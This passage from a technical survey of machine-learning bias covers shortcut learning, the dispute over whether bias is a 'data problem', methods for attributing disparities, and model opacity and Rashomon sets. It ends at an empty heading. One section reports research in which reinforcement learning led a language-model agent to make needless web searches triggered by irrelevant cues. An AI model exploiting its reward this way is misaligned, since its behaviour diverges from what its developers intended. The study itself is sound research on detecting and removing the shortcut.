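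A network may also prefer whichever cue is simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple cue and several complex ones all predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the complex cues in the test data did not reduce accuracy, but randomising the simple one reduced it to chance. This held across network designs, optimisers and regularisation methods. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined this preference precisely and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

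Simplicity bias explains well why a network uses one perfect cue and ignores another. It explains imperfect shortcuts less well, because a network that relies only on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, and those errors still push it to learn more during training. It also cannot explain the artificial task above, in which both cues are equally simple.

Gradient starvation occurs when learning one cue slows the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features leave little gradient for rarer ones. The slope of the log-loss has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a network can use the background to classify a photograph of a bird with a margin of 5, the photograph has about one seventy-fifth of the influence it had at a margin of 0, so the network learns little from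 the bird itself.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal one. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. The paper's remedy is the penalty on squared outputs, which Puli and colleagues later included among their four losses. They object that the paper's theory assumes training examples have almost nothing in common. Their artificial data does not meet that assumption, yet the remedy works there too. The objection applies to the formal theory, and the basic mechanism could still operate without that assumption. However, starvation does not fully explain the shortcut, because the leftover examples keep their full influence until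 the network fits them.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data with two cues, made one of them larger, and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier. Networks depended more on the larger cue when both were equally reliable, and sometimes even when it was less reliable. This tendency grew with the number of layers.

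They found the same thing in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape. They also trained the network on Waterbirds images in which the bird was a 99% reliable predictor of the label, and varied the reliability of the background. On birds with mismatched backgrounds, the network's accuracy fell much more than the best classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on those images. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than low worst-group accuracy, because the researchers changed the background directly.

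Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, and they prove that availability has no effect in a simplified linear network. This seems to conflict with the artificial task, in which a linear model failed. The difference is probably due to noise. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only two cues, so a model could not memorise the examples in which the larger cue indicated the wrong label. Puli and colleagues likewise point out that an earlier analysis assumed inputs without noise when it concluded that a linear model learns only the stable feature.

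### Larger models

Overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example, can easily memorise exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models rely more on shortcuts in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They reweighted the loss so that every group counted equally and varied the model's size.

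On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. A large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the rest. Because a small model can't memorise the rare examples, and the reweighted loss penalises errors on them heavily, it has to find cues that work for every group.

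The researchers checked this account with 3,000 artificial examples. Large models stopped doing worse than small ones when the researchers made the shortcut uninformative or made the groups equal in size. The stable features in these data are noisy and allow at most about 84% accuracy, while the shortcut gives 90%, so the shortcut adds information, as with the badly written digits.

A model does not have to be large to rely on a shortcut. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was high for small and large models alike. The linear model in Puli and colleagues' experiment had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, and it still relied on the shortcut when a perfect cue was available. In both experiments, the model could fit the exceptions by other means, as a large network almost always can.

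### Agents that use the wrong tool

Language models that act as agents can call tools such as web search. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training leads models to use shortcuts when choosing a tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

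In each training run, researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and to none of the mathematics problems. They then gave the trained model new mathematics problems with and without the cue and counted how often it searched the web. These new problems came from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and from GSM8K, which was new to the model.

| Cue added to the factual questions | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
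|---|---|---|
| A made-up label naming a web index as the source | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| A tag with the word "reference" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |

With the web-index label, for example, the search rate on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. In models trained without a cue, the rate changed by less than 2 points. The cue was unnecessary because the questions themselves show whether they are about facts or mathematics. But searching was useful for every training question with the cue, so nothing in the data contradicted the shortcut. The reward also did little to discourage it, since a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Accuracy did sometimes fall, though. On GSM8K, it was 81.6% with the instruction about tags and 93.4% without it.

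The reverse experiment had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems, and the model did not start running much more code on factual questions. They attribute this difference to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

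A further experiment swapped the cues. Adding programming cues to the factual questions, a task the model had learned, increased unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points. To have much effect, a cue therefore seems to need both a tool the model has learned to use and a meaning that suits that tool. With only two tasks, however, the effect of successful learning is hard to separate from other differences between search and code.

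The effect also depended on how strongly the cue was associated with factual questions. For the instruction about tags, the effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual, about 12 points when 80% or 90% were, and roughly zero at 70%. The apparent threshold is based on one training run of only 30 steps at each percentage. The paper's other results also come from single runs.

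Changing the reward removed the shortcut. Yang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less with every cue, and accuracy on those problems did not fall overall. The training questions still contained the cue, so the original reward was partly responsible for the behaviour. The judge worked here because needless searches on mathematics problems are easy to recognise, and the researchers already knew which behaviour to penalise.

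## Telling effects of the objective from errors in the data

Yang and colleagues could almost eliminate their model's tool-use shortcut by changing either the reward or the training questions, so it is hard to say which of the two caused it. The same difficulty arises in the long-running argument over whether bias in machine learning is "a data problem".

### The "data problem" dispute

The best-known exchange in this argument began in June 2020 with Yann LeCun's remark about the tool that turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the replies. Timnit Gebru, then a co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause, and listed five: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the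 system. But he maintained that the bias in this tool clearly came from the data.

LeCun's best argument is that deep networks learn their own features from raw pixels, whereas engineers used to design features by hand and could build in their assumptions about people. He doubted that choosing one kind of network over another would favour people of a certain type. He was partly right, because an average loss has no built-in preference for any race, so the data determine which group does badly. But the objective can still affect how badly that group does.

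The tool's makers also blamed unbalanced data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained the tool on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. Without a matching figure for the original data, this range doesn't show how much the more diverse set helped.

Several researchers objected that LeCun's remedy, making each category equally frequent during training, was an algorithmic choice. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the loss matters even with data on the whole American population. He predicted that squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look Black. These effects seem to be reversed, since in the earlier single-number example minimizing absolute error gave the majority's value and minimizing squared error gave a value in between. But El Mhamdi was right that changing the loss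 can change the output when the data stay the same.

Gebru's broader objection, quoted by VentureBeat from her tutorial, was that fairness "is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society. Police could use a face recogniser with equal error rates across groups to watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, and neither better data nor a better objective would prevent that. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) also traces problems to deployment, in addition to data collection and model development.

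Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that model design also contributes to bias. Her best argument is that to repair a data set, developers have to know in advance which attributes matter, then label those attributes and all their proxies. This is rarely feasible for large collections of images or text, and data sets don't agree on racial categories. If the data will stay imperfect, changing the model may be easier. Hooker cites the experiments on privacy protection and compression, and adds that the learning rate and the length of training mostly affect rare examples, because networks learn those later. She also worries that calling bias a “data problem” will lead people who design algorithms to treat it as someone else's responsibility.

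Most of Hooker's evidence concerns groups that are rare in the data, so it shows design choices worsening an existing imbalance. Bell and Sagun's experiments with balanced groups are better evidence that a gap between groups can widen without an imbalance. Hooker concludes that harm is a product of the data and the design together. If the two literally multiply, the harm may not divide into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area does not divide into a share from its width and a share from its height.

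### Changing one thing at a time

An objective-driven effect is the part of a disparity or learned rule that changes when only the objective changes. A data error is a fault in how people sampled, measured or labelled the examples that makes the data misstate the population or the outcome of interest. Attribution by intervention means changing one thing, keeping everything else fixed and measuring the effect on the disparity. An experimenter can test the objective by training on the same data with two objectives, and test the data by training with the same objective on two data sets.

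Suppose a developer trains the speech recogniser four times, once for each combination of dataset and loss. The dataset contains either the original 50 non-native recordings or those plus 450 more, and the loss is either the ordinary average or one that gives each group equal weight. The table gives invented gaps in word error rate between native and non-native speakers, in percentage points.

| | Average loss | Equal weight for each group |
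|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 14 | 6 |
| With 450 more non-native recordings | 5 | 4 |

Making both changes reduces the gap by 10 points. If the developer changes the objective first, that change removes 8 points and the new recordings remove 2. If the developer adds the recordings first, they remove 9 points and the new objective removes 1. The two effects overlap by 7 points, which either change could remove, so the table gives no basis for assigning those points to one or the other. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.5 points to the objective and 5.5 to the recordings, but this split is only a convention.

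In an interaction of this kind, the effect of one change depends on whether the other is made. If the gaps were 14, 10, 9 and 5, there would be no interaction, because the new objective would remove 4 points whichever recordings the developer used. There would then be only one way to split the reduction between the two changes.

In the first table, the effect of the objective is 8 points with the original recordings, so changing the objective is worth doing if new recordings are expensive. But this figure applies only to these recordings and these two objectives. A third objective might have a larger effect, and an experiment that finds no effect doesn't rule one out for objectives it didn't test.

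Some changes are hard to classify as changes to the data or to the objective. Copying each of the 50 non-native recordings until it appears 19 times gives the two groups equal totals. Keeping one copy of each and multiplying its loss by 19 gives a total loss with the same minimum, so a developer could make the same correction through the data or through the objective. This is why LeCun and his critics could both claim equal frequencies as their remedy. New recordings are different because they add speech that the existing recordings don't contain.

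### Noise, bias and variance

Experimenters can also split up the errors of a single training method. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, do this with a standard decomposition from statistics:

expected group error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error of the best possible predictor. Variance measures how much predictions change when the same method learns from a different sample. Bias, in this formula, measures how far the method's typical prediction is from the best one.

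For example, suppose a model estimates the number of words in recordings that have the same input features. The true counts average 10, with a variance of 4. Models trained on different samples give estimates that average 9, with a variance of 2. The expected squared error is 4 + (10 − 9)² + 2 = 7. The formula for yes-or-no decisions needs extra plus or minus signs, because variation between models can reduce error. Where the typical prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it is right.

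Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance of each group. Each difference suggests its own remedy. If the groups differ in variance, the developer should collect more examples from the group with the higher variance. A difference in bias suggests that the class of models can't fit both groups well. If the noise differs, the developer needs to measure something new about people, because Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can otherwise reach zero only if the predictions become worse than the best possible ones.

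In the earlier examples, the extra loss of 0.02 for a group with 50 recordings was variance, so more recordings reduced it. The minority's loss of 3.24 at θ = 0.8 was all bias. Letting the model see users' groups would remove this loss, as the diagnosis suggests, but minimising the highest group loss instead of the average would cut it to 1 with the same class of models. The bias term therefore combines the effects of the class of models and the averaging, and only a further experiment can separate them.

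Variance is the easiest term to estimate. Developers resample the training data many times, retrain the model on each sample, and measure how much the predictions differ. Noise is much harder to estimate because nobody has the best possible predictor. Developers can check how often people with similar features have different outcomes, but no estimate of noise is guaranteed to become accurate as data accumulate without assumptions about the population. The difference in bias between two models is easier to estimate than the bias of either one, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

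Chen and colleagues also draw learning curves, which plot a group's error against the number of training examples n. They fit the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where α, β and δ are constants for each group. The first part shrinks as data accumulate. What remains, δ, combines noise with any bias that more data cannot remove.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues used the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and leaves the gap in false positives at about 8.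 This agrees with Liu and colleagues' theorem that groups with different base rates have different error rates even under the best predictor.

Every method gave a higher noise estimate for men, which might explain why the model made more errors on men overall. The sizes of the estimates are hard to believe, though, because one method put the unavoidable error for men at no more than 4% and another at no less than 10%.

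To find out what else to measure, Chen and colleagues looked for groups with an unusually wide gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. They suggest that "manager" may be too coarse a category and that dividing it by type of job could help.

The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black patients had a much higher error than Hispanic patients, although about 10% to 11% of each group died. Group size and base rates therefore explain little of the difference in error. Some gaps shrank with more data, but others seemed to depend on the illness. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

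In the third task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate this gap.

These results support data collection over constraints on the model, at least where an accurate prediction matters to the person concerned. They don't show that the objective was harmless, because Chen and colleagues mostly varied the amount of data and trained for overall accuracy throughout. The paper also took the recorded labels as true and left historical bias in them out of its scope.

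### Gaps that depend on the sample

Variance also complicates attribution, because an experimenter who trains only one model per condition may mistake chance for an effect. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models on different samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 made the same prediction for one defendant, but only half predicted that another would reoffend, so a single model's prediction for the second defendant would depend on chance.

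Self-consistency measures how arbitrary a prediction is. It is the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a person, so it is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With a more flexible kind of model, about half of the COMPAS defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The distribution of self-consistency was almost the same for both racial groups. In an older version of the Adult data, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

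Cooper and colleagues then combined many models and declined to classify anyone on whom the models disagreed too much. Predictions on most of the standard fairness data sets were close to fair before any fairness method was applied. This is a serious reason to doubt older studies that claimed to remove large disparities from the same data. The approach helps less with the people left unclassified, since a court still has to decide what to do with them.

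### Outcome, inputs and training procedure

A decomposition from law and economics starts with scores instead of errors. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, consider an employer who ranks job applicants. They write D for the difference between two groups' averages and divide the difference in final scores as follows:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)].

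Here f is an applicant's true productivity, g is the employer's chosen measure of it, such as a manager's rating, h is the ideal score based only on the inputs the employer collected, and t is the trained model's score. The four terms are the groups' real difference in productivity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage, and the contributions of the outcome measure, the inputs and the training procedure.

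Suppose the advantaged group is 5 points more productive on average and managers rate it 10 points higher. The inputs preserve 80% of any difference, so the ideal score has a gap of 8 points, but the trained model has a gap of 11. Of those 11 points, structural disadvantage accounts for 5, the outcome measure for 5, the inputs for −2 and the training procedure for 3.

These contributions always add up to the total, but they depend on the order of the steps. If the employer's inputs come before the managers' ratings, the gap goes from 5 to 4 and then to 8, so the inputs now contribute −1 and the ratings 4. This is the same problem as in the two-by-two table, but a formula with a fixed order hides it.

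The two decompositions also define disparity differently. A perfect predictor has no gap under Chen and colleagues' definition, because it makes no errors, whereas it still has the gap D(f) under Kleinberg and colleagues'. Kleinberg and colleagues' decomposition can detect a badly chosen outcome, which Chen and colleagues' cannot. But its "training procedure" includes the choice of training examples as well as the optimisation, so it can't settle the dispute between LeCun and his critics.

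Kleinberg and colleagues come close to LeCun's view when they describe the trained rule as more or less inevitable once people have chosen the outcome, the inputs and the data. Puli and colleagues' maximum-margin experiments count against this, since different losses produced different rules from the same examples. But Kleinberg and colleagues are right that outsiders can investigate a model in ways they could not investigate a human manager. They propose that firms keep their training data and records, so that an auditor can retrain the model and see whether a much more accurate one was available. This would expose a firm that had trained its model badly, but would miss a disparity caused by minimising the average loss well.

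### When the records are correct

Disputes about "biased data" are hardest to settle when every record is accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm where women are less productive because the workplace is hostile to them. They point out that a model can predict how women will do at the firm, but not how they would do if the firm changed. The productivity figures contain no data error. A fairness constraint would lead the model to recommend more women, so part of the disparity is objective-driven by the definition above, even though the firm's behaviour caused it. Showing that a change to the objective reduces a disparity therefore doesn't establish where the disparity came from, which takes other evidence.

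*On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues that changing the algorithm can be more realistic than collecting a perfectly balanced database. Databases often reflect real inequality, so a perfectly balanced one may be impossible to collect.

A small group sampled in proportion, such as the 50 non-native recordings out of 1,000, is an easier case because recording more non-native speakers would help whether or not the sample counts as biased.

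The third case is a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but developers had trained it to predict how much patients' care would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, and fewer of them qualified for help than their health justified. *No-boundary thinking*, a paper on AI in precision medicine, cites the study as an example of how a seemingly effective stand-in for the truth can cause bias.

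An invented example shows how the disparity can arise without any errors in the records. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,500 a year to a white patient's costs and $2,000 to a Black patient's, and the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. A white patient then qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five. This difference would remain even if the model predicted every bill to the dollar, so more records, a richer class of models or longer training would not remove it.

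Chen and colleagues' method would find no gap here if it compared predicted costs with actual costs. In Kleinberg and colleagues' scheme, the whole problem is in the choice of outcome, D(g) − D(f). Whether to call it a data error depends on what the label is supposed to mean. A bill of $8,000 is a correct record of spending, but it is misleading if used as a record of need. The loss, the averaging, the class of models and the optimiser can all be sound, because the mistake was in the developers' choice of what to predict. Someone who knows how hospitals spend money is more likely to notice that mistake than someone who studies the training curves.

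### Which data errors matter most

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced different faults into training data to compare them. They kept accuracy as the training goal and either removed members of a disadvantaged group or changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. The table shows, in percentage points, the gap between the groups in true positive rate, which is the share of people with the favourable label whom the model identifies.

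| Data and groups | No change | Group removed entirely | 20% of its favourable labels changed | All of them changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

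Removing members of the group usually made little difference. Even for income by gender, removing 80% of the women raised the gap by only 1 point, and the gap widened sharply only when no women were left. Wrong labels did much more damage. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation, but they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

Wrong labels did most harm where the data contained strong proxies for group membership. In the income, crime and chest X-ray data, a separate model could predict people's groups almost perfectly from the other features. It did much worse on the COMPAS and employment data, where changing the labels had no statistically significant effect on the gap. This makes sense, because a model can lower its predictions for one group only if it can recognise the group. In the employment data, the wrong labels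 also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies, wrong labels widened the gap less.

They also suggest that leaving a group out may be better than including it with some wrong labels. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak.

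The results on underrepresentation come from two tasks with medical images and others with tables of personal data, so they may not carry over to speech recognition, where the same sound can stand for different words in different accents. If a model does well on a group it never saw in training, the same rule must work for that group and the one it was trained on, so minimizing average error involves little trade-off between them. It's also unclear whether changing a fifth of a group's labels is as large an error as removing a fifth of its members, and the experiments don't measure how common either is in practice.

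Most developers could not repeat the test on their own data, because their test labels would contain the same errors as their training labels. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible target labels, which might have exposed the problem with using health costs as the target. They acknowledge that a distorted data set may be impossible to tell from an accurate record of real differences between groups.

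### Watching a model learn

Comparing finished models can show that a change in the data or the objective mattered, but not how. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should study the whole course of training so that they can eventually predict a model's biases before training it. Developers can already predict a language model's final loss fairly well from its size and the computing power they plan to use, but they have no comparable method for predicting bias.

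No known training method reliably makes an image generator show women in each profession as often as they appear in US employment statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics isn't enough. DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", so OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

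Saved copies from different stages of training could help explain such failures. If a disparity appears early and then shrinks, as bias amplification did in Hall and colleagues' experiments, stopping training too soon is a plausible cause. If it first appears when developers begin training on human preferences, they should examine that stage. Timing alone can't prove the cause, since the data, the learning rate and the model's abilities may change together. To identify the cause, developers would have to go back to an earlier copy, change one thing and continue training.

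## Why a loss that scores only outputs leaves models opaque

Developers would need fewer of these experiments if they could read a trained model and see which cues it uses. With most neural networks they cannot, even though they have the code and every parameter.

### What makes a model opaque

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy. A bank might hide a scoring formula that fits on one line, and publishing the formula would solve the problem. The second is a lack of training, as when a loan officer cannot read program code that a colleague could easily explain. The third, which this section covers, is that the outputs of a model such as a large neural network remain hard to explain even if its owner publishes everything and its readers are experts.

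Interpretability is the usual word for the opposite of opacity, but Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers use it for several properties. Simulatability means a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means each input, parameter and step has a meaning people can put into words. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it reaches a single solution.

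A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be opaque as a whole even though each of its decisions is clear. With 20 questions on each path, it can have about a million endpoints, which is too many for anyone to understand together, but anyone can explain a single decision by listing its 20 answers.

A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a person can see how much each input added. But if the model has 5,000 inputs and thousands of them each add a little, a list of those amounts explains very little. The weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes age. Suppose half of a population is old. Among old people, 80% are vaccinated, and flu strikes 15% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated. Among young people, 20% are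 vaccinated, and the flu rates are 2% and 5%. Overall, 12.4% of vaccinated people and 8% of unvaccinated people get flu. A model that predicts flu without using age therefore gives vaccination a positive weight, although the vaccine lowers the risk in both age groups.

A model's opacity depends on its size and inputs, and on whether someone wants to explain one decision or the whole model. A person could plot everything a network with a dozen parameters does. Reading the parameters of the large Whisper model at one per second would take 48 years and explain little, because a single parameter has no meaning on its own. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network. He adds that human decision-makers also lack all three forms of transparency he describes, so opacity alone is not a reason to prefer a human judge.

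### The argument

Suppose a small network scores loan applicants from their debt, d, and their number of missed payments, m. Its two internal units hold d and m, and the score is 2d + m. In a second network, the units hold d + m and d − m, and the score is 1.5(d + m) + 0.5(d − m), which also equals 2d + m. Only the first network's units have obvious meanings. But the two networks' scores match for every applicant, so their average loss is the same on any data set.

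The loss depends only on a model's outputs. Many models have nearly the same loss, and the interpretable ones do not have a lower loss than the others. So if a trained model is interpretable, something other than the loss must have made it so. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue this for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Developers train these models to predict text, and that objective does not require a model's internal representations to divide into meaningful units.

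This argument concerns the loss on a single example, which is one of the four parts of the objective. It does not depend on errors in the data.

Training on a loss that scores only outputs can still produce interpretable structure, even though the loss does not require it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes early studies of networks trained on text that found individual neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. To conclude that trained models will usually be opaque, one must therefore also assume that interpretable models are a small share of those that training is likely to reach. The loan example makes this assumption plausible, because infinitely many pairs of mixtures of d and m can produce the same score, but very few of those pairs keep d and m separate. How real networks arrange their features, including by superposition,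 is a separate empirical question.

### Penalties on the weights

However, developers rarely minimise the average loss alone. They often add a regulariser, such as weight decay, which depends directly on the weights and so can differ between models with identical outputs.

In the loan example, weight decay gives the lower penalty to the more opaque network, which mixes debt and missed payments. Its squared weights add up to 6.5, compared with 7 in the network that keeps the two apart. A penalty on the weights' absolute values reverses the order, with totals of 6 for the mixed network and 5 for the other, which has fewer connections.

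An objective can favour interpretable models if developers add a suitable term, but the usual regularisers have a different purpose, and smaller weights do not necessarily make a model easier to interpret. Gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions does not guarantee interpretability either. A network can rely on a simple cue, such as background colour, and still store it in a form that nobody can read.

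### Equally good models with different reasons

The claim that many models have nearly the same loss has good support. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class whose loss is within a small margin of the best. In the notation of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), it contains every model f with

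Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f\*) + ε,

where f\* is the best model and ε is the margin. If the best model makes errors on 27% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model with an error rate of up to 28% belongs to the set.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, using 23 features to predict whether people will default on a loan. To see how much a model relied on a feature, the researchers shuffled that feature's values among people and measured how much the loss rose.

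| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score shuffled | Recent credit inquiries shuffled | Card debt shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of error, which are two to three points. Yet card debt was the most important of these features for logistic regression and made no difference to the additive model. If a bank refused an applicant a loan, the correct explanation could therefore depend on which model the bank had used.

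D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examine what this means for models in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Underspecification concerns which of the good models in the Rashomon set a particular procedure might produce.

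Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 applicants. One relies on missed payments and the other on postcode, and each gives its prediction a probability of 0.8. The last row shows a new city where half the applicants default and postcode does not help predict which ones.

| | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All errors | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
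| Errors in group A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Errors in group B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Errors in the new city | 20% | 50% |

The average loss and overall accuracy give the bank no reason to prefer one model over the other. The postcode model contains a disparity and a shortcut, but neither affects the average. If the bank's staff could read the model, they would see that it uses the postcode and might ask about both problems before lending.

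If the bank's model is opaque, the bank has to find problems by testing it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The bank could compare error rates between groups, try the model on data from another city, or change only the postcode on an application and see whether the prediction changes. Any of these would reveal the model's reliance on postcodes, but the bank would only think to run them if it already suspected that groups, cities or postcodes matter.

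D'Amour and colleagues ran stress tests on models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every field, models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, did equally well on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests. Retraining a model that has passed an audit may therefore produce one that would fail the same audit.

They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut really does improve predictions, as colour did for the badly written digits. In those cases, every well-trained model should have the same fault. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. Test accuracy could not reveal this problem, but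 a doctor reading the model would probably question the link between asthma and lower risk.

A model can be simple enough to read and still be biased. The health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs instead of illness, and a one-line formula that predicted costs could have done the same.

### Simple models among the best ones

A stronger objection is that although the loss does not measure interpretability, this matters little because there is often an interpretable model that is just as accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that if the data allow a large and varied set of accurate models, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

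Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that if every complex model has a simple one close to it, a large enough Rashomon set (the set of models nearly as good as the best) must contain simple models. For example, suppose a bank's model refuses loans to applicants whose risk score is above a cut-off between 0 and 1, and a cut-off counts as simple if it has one decimal place. Simple cut-offs are 0.1 apart, so any range at least 0.1 wide must contain one. If every cut-off from 0.43 to 0.58 is nearly as good as the best, the bank can use 0.5 and the model will perform nearly as well. A narrower range, such as 0.43 to 0.46, may contain no simple cut-off.

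Semenova and colleagues also measured how the Rashomon set changes as the class of models grows, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 data sets. In every case, the best model's training error fell at first and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of the class.

For example, on data that FICO released for a competition to explain black-box models, a decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72% accuracy, much the same as the neural network and the boosted trees. A computer found the tree in 8.1 seconds. According to Rudin and colleagues, the competition's organisers had thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable.

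These results are good evidence that opacity is often avoidable. They are consistent with the output-only argument, because the same Rashomon set contains both the seven-endpoint tree and the neural network, and minimising the loss does not favour the tree, so someone has to search for it. For some kinds of simple model this search is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but recent algorithms can list all the good small trees for many data sets. The full list has other uses, such as choosing a less discriminatory model from among equally accurate ones.

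### When there may be no short rule

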